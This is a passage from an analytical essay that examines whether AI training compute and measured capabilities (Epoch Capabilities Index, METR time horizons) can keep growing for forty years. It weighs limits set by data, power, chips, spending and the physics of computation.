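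Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute for the ten largest models to the use of more chips, and 48% for the five largest. It left out utilization (u) because the sample was small and the trend slight. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips.

Longer training runs are the clearest example of a source of growth that must stop. Training times for leading language models have increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). If that continued for forty years from a run of nine months, a single run would last half a million years. The practical limit is economic and much closer, because chips and methods keep improving and a shorter run that starts later can overtake a very long one. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months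 and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029).

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives total growth of 4.8-fold a year and again attributes about a third of it to longer runs. Without that third of the doublings, growth would slow to about 2.8-fold a year. This doesn't quite agree with the figure of 1.4-fold growth from longer runs, which accounts for only about a fifth of the doublings. Removing that factor would leave growth of 3.4-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, or by spreading one run over several clusters, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

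Reallocating existing data centres to single training runs is another gain that can happen only once. In his 2023 talk at Stanford, Sutskever said that early gains came from this reallocation. Once a whole data centre is used to train one model, the next increase requires a new data centre. The fraction u also has a limit, since no run can use more than 100% of a chip's speed.

Part of the rise in chip speed is also temporary. NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, circuits designed for the matrix multiplications in neural networks in 2017, and support for 4-bit numbers in 2024. Shorter numbers take less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them. But going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is down to a single bit. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del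 Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) object that "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of NVIDIA's chips, compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4. That comparison gives nearly double the rate of progress that they find.

The remaining sources of growth are more chips and better chips. The number of chips can keep rising as long as budgets do, but if the supercomputer trends continue, a machine would cost $200 billion by June 2030 and need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. Only the fall in the cost of computation has compounded for decades.

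### Is computing still getting ten times cheaper every five years?

Schmidhuber's rule of a tenfold gain every five years means that the amount of computation per dollar of hardware doubles every 18 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs (graphics processing units, which do many simple calculations in parallel) from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic. Both rates are close to Schmidhuber's, but his rule is about computation per dollar, which grew more slowly than speed because the chips' release prices doubled about every five years.

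Allowing for price increases, computation per dollar doubled roughly every two years at 16 bits (1/1.43 − 1/5.03 ≈ 1/2.0) and every 2.5 years at 32 bits. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate by Hobbhahn and colleagues that the price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years. For whole supercomputers, annual growth of 2.5-fold in computing power and 1.9-fold in cost implies that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years.

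| | Doubling of computation per dollar | Tenfold gain | Gain over forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's rule | 1.5 years | 5 years | 100 million times |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 2 years | 6.6 years | 1 million times |
| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 16-bit | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 1 million times |
| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 32-bit | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 65,000 times |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 57,000 times |

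Recent AI hardware has therefore improved more slowly than Schmidhuber's rule implies. Going from a device that matches one brain to one that matches ten billion brains would take 66 to 84 years at the measured rates, instead of fifty. This doesn't refute his long-run average, which covers 75 years and many kinds of machine. Some products have beaten that average for a time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* also cites figures for Intel's processors, whose consumer prices fell 42% a year from 2004 to 2013, or tenfold in a little over four years.

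If budgets stopped growing and the one-time gains ran out, training compute would follow a slow path like the one in the scaling calculations. It would grow at roughly the measured rate of a doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, which is about 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, or five to six powers of ten in forty years. The fast path also requires budgets to keep multiplying.

Even the slower rate may overstate the practical improvement in chips, because peak speed is only useful if data arrive in time. The size and bandwidth of the memory attached to NVIDIA's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, bandwidth grows eightfold in a decade, while 32-bit speed grows more than sixtyfold. A program that spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory therefore speeds up far less than the growth in peak speed suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of hardware performance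 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so recent purchases have narrowed the gap for this use.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace to price. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that computing power per watt rose 1.34-fold a year, doubling every 2.4 years, and attributes almost all of the gain to better chips. Total computing power grew faster, at 2.5-fold a year, so most of the increase came from using more electricity.

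### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ability is harder to track than hardware because benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) no longer distinguish the best models once scores near the maximum. This tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a forty-year record would need about 13 to 40 successive benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. It began with nearly 40 of them. Its statistical model gives every AI model an ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, d, and a steepness, a. The expected score is then

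score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A large *a* means that scores rise steeply over a narrow range of ability, so models soon score near the benchmark's maximum. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This allows comparisons between two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an ability score.

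The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But adding models and benchmarks shifts the values, so scores from different editions shouldn't be combined. Epoch AI's table of September 2026 has GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, at 162. Globaia, a website that charts the index, has GPT-4 at 122 and the highest-scoring model at 174. The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks, including that developers can train models specifically for them.

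Progress on this scale sped up in 2024. Using data back to December 2021, Epoch AI measured gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it, though it warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the later rate at 15.5 points, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Its September analysis compared types of model instead. "Reasoning models", which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without this training gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

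The acceleration seems real, at least on these tests. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. A forecast of decades depends on whether the steeper trend can last, which two years of data can't settle. If it comes from shifting computation into reinforcement learning, which started from a small share of the total, it will slow when that share stops growing, just as growth from longer training runs must slow.

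They are also noisy. The record rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025, then by nearly 5 in the next two months. A single quarter's growth is therefore weak evidence of either a ceiling or a takeoff.

A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, according to a report of 17 November 2026 listed among its *Publications*. None of the models met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI.

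### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. Its 50% time horizon for a model is the length of task that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
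2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans. The time horizon is where this curve crosses 50%.
4. It plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

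In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and published doubling times for three periods. The figures in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
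| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17x |

(The new suite's figure since 2019 uses old estimates for the models from before 2023.)

The doubling time varies by a factor of more than two depending on the starting year, whereas perfectly exponential growth would give the same doubling time for all three periods. This difference compounds, so after five years the horizon would be about 630 times longer at the slowest of the new rates and 1.6 million times longer at the fastest. The short period reflects current methods, but it includes few models and is more likely to capture a temporary burst than a lasting rate.

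Some of the variation may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2024, which probably made growth in those years look faster than it was.

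It can't explain all of the recent speed, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes (interval 32 to 106), and Claude Opus 4.5, from nine months later, had one of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729). Both horizons are above the easy stretch, and together they imply a doubling every 113 days. That is still faster than the rate since 2019, though the wide intervals make this estimate very uncertain.

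The suite has also run short of hard tasks, which METR needs because it can locate a model's horizon only with tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. METR had doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but had timed people on only five of them. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had been useful for 14 months since METR first published its results, about as long as an ordinary benchmark.

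Critics also object to what the horizon measures. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% success is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability, and that performance on software tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the tasks too artificial and the sample of human workers too small and biased. These are strong objections to reading a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of someone's job, and METR also warns against that reading. They are weaker objections to the growth rate, since the trend at 80% success has a very similar slope, as Marcus acknowledges.

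*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, tested how errors in the human timings would affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The post did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better workers, which could bias the doubling time itself.

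METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as it could for most of METR's earlier tasks. The growth rate METR measured may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work that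 depends on judgement.

### How the series compare with forty years

All of these series are short compared with the decades the claim covers. The table extends each one by forty years to show what continuing at "the present rate" would mean.

| Series | Period of the data | Measured growth | After forty more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.4x a year | 5×10^25 times |
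| Computing power of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5x a year | 8×10^15 times |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2016–2024 | 2.4x a year | 2×10^15 times |
| 32-bit speed of NVIDIA datacenter GPUs | mid-2000s–2025 | doubles in 1.67 years | 16 million times |
| METR's time horizon | 2019–2025 | doubles in 196.5 days | 2×10^22 times |
| ECI, reasoning models | 2024–2026 | 14 points a year | 560 points higher |

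The general record of computing prices is longer than the forty-year forecast, and it is the only series with a precedent for continuing another forty years. The longest of the other series covers about half that time, and the two direct measures of ability cover a sixth or less.

None of the series shows a clear slowdown yet, but that is little evidence about when one might come. METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, because with only early data, small changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings. An exponential curve fits the data better for now, but it would do so whether growth was going to slow in five years or in fifty years.

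METR's unit will also stop making sense well before the forty years are over, because nobody could time a person on a task longer than a human career, which is about 80,000 working hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon would reach that length in 2029 at the fastest of METR's doubling times and in 2033 at the slowest.

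## Limits set by physics, energy, data and money

Measured trends can't show when growth will end, but researchers can estimate how much text, money, electricity and other energy is available. Each supply limits how large a training run can be. Researchers can then use the rate at which runs are growing to estimate when they would reach that limit.

The table does this for the nearest limits, starting from Grok 4's 5×10^26 training FLOP in mid-2025. The first limit comes from a count of public text. The others come from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study of the largest training run that supplies available by 2030 could support.

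| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) | Date at 5x a year | Date at 1.36x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | 5×10^28 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Electric power in 2030 | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 2027–2030 | 2037–2052 |
| AI chips made by 2030 | 10^29 to 5×10^30 | 2028–2031 | 2042–2055 |
| Text, images and video | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 2028–2033 | 2041–2067 |
| Delays inside the cluster | 3×10^30 to 10^32 | 2030–2033 | 2053–2065 |

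Training would run into all of these limits by about 2033 at fivefold growth, but most of them are decades away at 1.36-fold growth. The limits on power and chips would hardly matter at the slower rate, because they are based on the supply in 2030, and people will keep building power stations and chip factories after that.

### Running out of text

Public text is likely to run short first. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In a revised version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The revised estimate has four steps:

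1. The size of Google's index suggests about 250 billion public web pages, although the interval runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. At roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that makes around 500 trillion tokens.
2. Much of this text is junk. From experiments on filtering, the researchers judged that 10% to 40% of it is good enough to train on.
3. A model can go through the same text several times. The researchers assumed that this could stretch the stock up to fivefold, which brings it to the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).
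4. The largest datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The researchers combined this trend with a projection based on available compute, and looked for the year in which a single run would need the whole stock.

The 2022 forecast failed because its estimate of the stock of training text was 10 to 25 times too small. It assumed that books, scientific papers and similar collections made up about half of all high-quality text, which gave a total of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that some repetition does little harm, which raised it another two- to fivefold. But the date when the text runs out is not very sensitive to such errors. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock 25 times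 larger lasts less than four years longer.

When the stock of text runs out depends on how developers use it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers would exhaust it in 2027 if they trained on five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The small LLaMA-3 model used over ninety times the optimum, but developers mostly do this with small models. They can also keep enlarging the model without adding text. By Hoffmann's formula, compute could then grow up to another hundredfold before the gains level off, which would take about three years at fivefold annual growth.

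Several newer experiments have studied training when text is scarce but compute is not. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), researchers trained hundreds of models on up to 6 billion different tokens, with up to 16 passes through the same text. Repeated text still helped, but it also caused overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. Larger models overfitted faster. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, removed about 70% of the penalty from overfitting.

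Another remedy is ensembling, which means training several models and combining their predictions. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), ensembling let loss keep falling as compute grew, with the data fixed at 100 million tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also covers self-distillation, in which a model learns from text generated by an earlier model of the same kind. Done correctly, self-distillation improved on the best ordinary training with the same data.

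These results make a sudden stop in 2028 less likely, but they come from very small datasets. The stock of public text is about three million times larger than 100 million tokens, and nobody has shown that the same methods work as well at that scale. Extra compute also can't lower the loss below a certain floor when the amount of text is fixed, so these methods postpone the data limit without removing it.

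Synthetic data, which AI models generate, might remove the data limit. The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* describes the evidence as mixed. Models that train repeatedly on model output can drift towards uniform and unrealistic text, but synthetic data works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI roughly estimated how much extra compute synthetic data would need in the general case. If a model improves its output by writing out intermediate steps, producing the training text takes about as much compute as the training itself, so the total doubles. If compute grows fivefold a year, that doubling delays progress by only five months. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative, since nobody had yet done this for the main training of a leading model.

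Images and video are the other large reserve. Epoch AI guessed that an image or a second of video holds as much information as 22 text tokens, which would add about 400 trillion tokens. The true equivalent could be anywhere from 2 to 290 text tokens, which is one reason the data limit has the widest range in the table. The slow path needs this reserve too, because after forty years at 1.36-fold growth, a model with the usual balance of size and data would need about 19 quadrillion tokens. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion.

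### Power, chips and delays

Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit on training runs by 2030, followed by chips, and judged that a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible. A run of that size would continue the study's starting rate of fourfold growth a year. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, training compute would grow from Grok 4's level to 1.6×10^30 FLOP by mid-2030, eight times what Epoch AI judged feasible. If its central estimate is right, growth would have to slow before then.

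Epoch AI compared the power needed for a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP with the power supply. Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, trained on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision numbers to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

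US data centre capacity could grow from 40 to about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. The estimate ranges from 2 to 45 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, a later project with the Electric Power Research Institute, estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

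Data-centre construction has been fast so far. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and the company forecasts more than 10 in 2027. Any one training run would use only part of that, but 8 gigawatts by 2030 still looks quite attainable.

Money can solve much of the power problem, given time. Developers can build a gas plant in under two years, and the United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas power between 2000 and 2010. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large data centre and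 four to five for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster. A company that wants ten times more computing must therefore commit money earlier, when it knows less about what the result will be worth.

In 2024, the bottleneck in producing AI chips was making fast memory and packaging it with the processor, two stages that come after making the silicon itself. Epoch AI projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It estimated that one developer could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a training run in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. If that is about a quarter of the world's stock, as the study assumed, the stock must grow from around 20 million at the end of 2025 to nearly 400 million, roughly doubling each year. It tripled in 2025. Supply has kept growing quickly since then. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Google's AI chips shipped by Broadcom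 doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Even so, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage soon, mainly for AI agents that work with very long texts. The price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% by May 2026. A shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, but efficiency is improving fast enough that the small models should soon match today's best. A shortage would also be a sign of strong demand, and high prices give companies a reason to build more capacity.

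The last limit in the table comes from the order in which a network does its calculations. Training processes text in batches and adjusts the weights after each one. Many chips can share a batch, but they must compute the layers one after another and exchange results, which takes a few hundred microseconds per layer. Larger models have more layers and need more text. Beyond a certain size, larger batches add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI estimates that these constraints limit a nine-month training run to between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Better wiring between chips would raise this limit.

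None of these limits looks likely to halt progress before 2030. In the later report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expected all the main trends to continue growing exponentially until then. It thought the most credible reasons for growth to become faster or slower than these trends were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

### How long can spending keep growing?

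Bigger budgets have supplied about three-fifths of past doublings in training compute, but the size of the economy limits how large budgets can get. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. This is 3% of US output (about $33 trillion) and almost 1% of world output (perhaps $110 trillion). Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing by 70% a year.

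The number of years until spending equals output is the logarithm of the ratio between them divided by the logarithm of the growth factor. For total AI spending and world output:

1. World output is 110 times as large as AI spending.
2. The natural logarithm of 110 is 4.70, and that of 1.7 is 0.53.
3. 4.70 / 0.53 gives 8.9 years, which is 2035.

The table repeats the calculation for other series, with output held at today's level.

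| Spending | Starting value | Growth | Reaches US output | Reaches world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | $40 billion a year (2026) | 4x a year | 4.8 years | 5.7 years |
| All AI capital spending | $1 trillion a year (2026) | 1.7x a year | 6.6 years | 8.9 years |
| Cost of the leading AI supercomputer | $7 billion (2025) | 1.9x a year | 13 years | 15 years |

Ordinary economic growth hardly changes this. If world output grew by 5% a year, the 8.9 years would become 9.8. The practical limit on AI spending is also much lower than total output, because people need most of that output for other things. AI spending would reach a tenth of world output in about four and a half years.

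Before then, the leading developers can still take a larger share of existing chips, but only for a few years. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, which gives them about 80% within five years. Continuing to grow fourfold a year after that would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

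That is possible in principle. The world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, and AI that could replace most of them would justify enormous investment. In its 2030 study, Epoch AI cites standard economic models in which growth then accelerates tenfold or more. But even if world output grew by 30% a year, AI spending growing by 70% a year would overtake it in 17 or 18 years, so the present growth in spending could not last forty years.

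Progress would continue even if spending leveled off, because companies would still buy newer and better chips every year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong, projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that matching the scaling of the six years or so since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Compute would then grow about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year instead of fivefold.

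### The efficiency limit of conventional chips

Once budgets level off, growth depends on better hardware, and physics limits how much computation a joule of energy can buy. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is 2.9×10^−21 joules. The reason is that erasing maps two possible states, 0 and 1, onto a single one. The laws of physics don't allow information to vanish, so the difference has to go somewhere, and it goes into the random motion of the surroundings, which is heat. Ordinary logic circuits erase information all the time. A circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, for example, usually leaves no way to tell from an output of 0 what the inputs were.

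Real chips need far more energy than this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far conventional chips could still improve. (CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all of today's processors.) They added up the two main uses of energy in an operation:

- *Switching transistors.* A transistor needs well over Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, at least about 3×10^−20 joules per switch. Even a very simple 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors, and perhaps as many as 3,000.
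- *Charging wires.* The energy depends on how many wires an operation charges, how long they are, how much charge they hold and the square of the voltage. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts, and the estimate allows for anything from 0.1 to 0.6.

They gave each quantity a range, drew many random combinations and calculated the efficiency for each. The central estimate was 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Longer numbers need more circuitry, so this is equivalent to about 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times what the H100 achieves.

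If efficiency keeps improving at the measured rate of 1.34-fold a year, a 200-fold margin will last about 18 years from the H100's release in 2022, until around 2040. The 200-fold estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in each direction (one standard deviation), but because improvement compounds, the corresponding range is only 13 to 24 years. The efficiency limit is therefore one of the easier limits to date, provided that chips stay conventional. The estimate leaves out optical connections, processors that compute inside the memory, carbon nanotubes and several other technologies that might be ready by then.

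The efficiency limit also sets a minimum price for computation. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If manufacturing eventually cost nothing and chips became 207 times as efficient, the same computation would cost about $14 in electricity instead of $33,000 for the chip and its electricity, making it about 2,300 times cheaper. At the measured rate of a doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, computation per dollar would reach that limit in 22 to 28 years. The million-fold gain that the price trend implies over forty years would therefore need much cheaper electricity, shorter numbers or a different kind of chip. The slow path could still continue if budgets rose about a hundredfold over the forty years, or 12% a year.

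### Forty years at fivefold growth

The example of training compute growing fivefold a year for forty years shows what an exponential trend eventually demands:

1. 5^40 is about 9×10^27.
2. Multiplied by Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, this gives a training run of about 5×10^54 FLOP.
3. If each FLOP erased only one bit at room temperature, the run would release 5×10^54 × 2.9×10^−21, or about 1.3×10^34 joules.
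4. The Sun gives off 3.8×10^26 joules a second, or 1.2×10^34 joules a year.

One training run would need slightly more energy than the Sun radiates in all directions in a year, even on the extremely optimistic assumption that each FLOP erases only one bit. With the best conventional chips that Ho and colleagues consider likely, it would need about 80,000 years of the Sun's output.

If training kept growing fivefold each year, a single run would use a whole year's supply of energy long before year forty. The next table shows how many years this would take.

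| A year's supply of | Best conventional chips, 4-bit | One erased bit per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity (about 30,000 terawatt-hours) | 13 years | 20 years |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 20 years | 27 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 33 years | 40 years |

Better chips and much more energy prolong progress only a little. A power supply fifty thousand times larger than today's, roughly what all the sunlight reaching the Earth would provide, adds less than seven years.

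Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs, so it doesn't have to erase anything at each step. In principle it can also recover most of the electrical energy that a conventional chip turns into heat when it switches. There would then be no fixed minimum of heat per operation, and the comparison with the Sun would no longer apply. But the computer has to keep or undo its intermediate results, and reversible circuits save energy by switching slowly, so it would need more of them to do the same work. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate and consider them very challenging to build with today's technology. We can't rule them out over forty years, but we also can't predict them by extending the current trend, because it comes from chips that work differently.

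Heat is also the weak point in Schmidhuber's forecast of a small, cheap device that matches all human brains combined, because Bremermann's limit concerns only speed. If each operation erased one bit, a device doing his 10^30 operations a second would give off 2.9 gigawatts of heat, about as much power as three nuclear reactors produce. With the best conventional chips, it would need about sixty times the world's electricity. His device would therefore have to compute reversibly to be small and cheap to run.

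Slower growth would stay within these limits. If training compute grew 1.36-fold a year, the largest run after forty years would use about 10^32 FLOP. On chips near the conventional limit, using 16-bit numbers, that run would draw about 12 gigawatts for a year, which is within the range Epoch AI expects for the largest runs of 2030. With 4-bit arithmetic on the best conventional chips, compute could grow steadily by up to about 1.7-fold a year for forty years without a single run needing more than the world's present electricity supply. Inputs can therefore keep growing for forty years, but only at a small fraction of the recent rate.

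### What slower computing would mean for ability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how a slowdown in compute would affect progress on METR's time horizons. They assume that an AI system's horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve mainly through experiments, which also use compute. Under these assumptions, a slowdown in compute slows both the growth of training runs and the discovery of better methods.

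Both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Within the model, this implies a simple rule:

growth rate of horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, horizons also grow half as fast.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained by a consistent method. Models trained with more compute had longer horizons, and the horizon grew at about the same rate in both families over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The horizons of the largest models levelled off somewhat, but less so once the researchers allowed for an imperfect balance between model size and data. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

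They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because models reach that milestone later, after more years of slow growth. If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling-off might suggest, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

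*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) had predicted a milder effect. It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the difference. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, such investment can't help much, because research on algorithms needs the same scarce compute. When they tested this assumption by adding human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so human researchers alone make little difference. The model deliberately excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without needing more compute. If that happened, horizons would grow much faster than the model forecasts.

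The rule also gives a rough idea of the slow path. In OpenAI's data, compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so *c* is close to one. If compute grew 1.36-fold a year, horizons would grow at about the same rate, doubling about every 27 months instead of every 196 days. They would reach the length of a human career around 2057, instead of 2033 at the slowest rate METR measured.

This estimate extends a relationship found in seven years of data over thirty more, and diminishing returns would push the date back further. But if growth in compute falls to what better chips alone can provide, capability will not keep growing at its present rate for forty years, though it could still grow a great deal.

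## Better algorithms and automated research as further sources of growth

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. If methods can keep improving on roughly the same hardware, capability could grow quickly long after budgets level off. That would require either many improvements that don't depend on scale or AI systems that do much of the research themselves.

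### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

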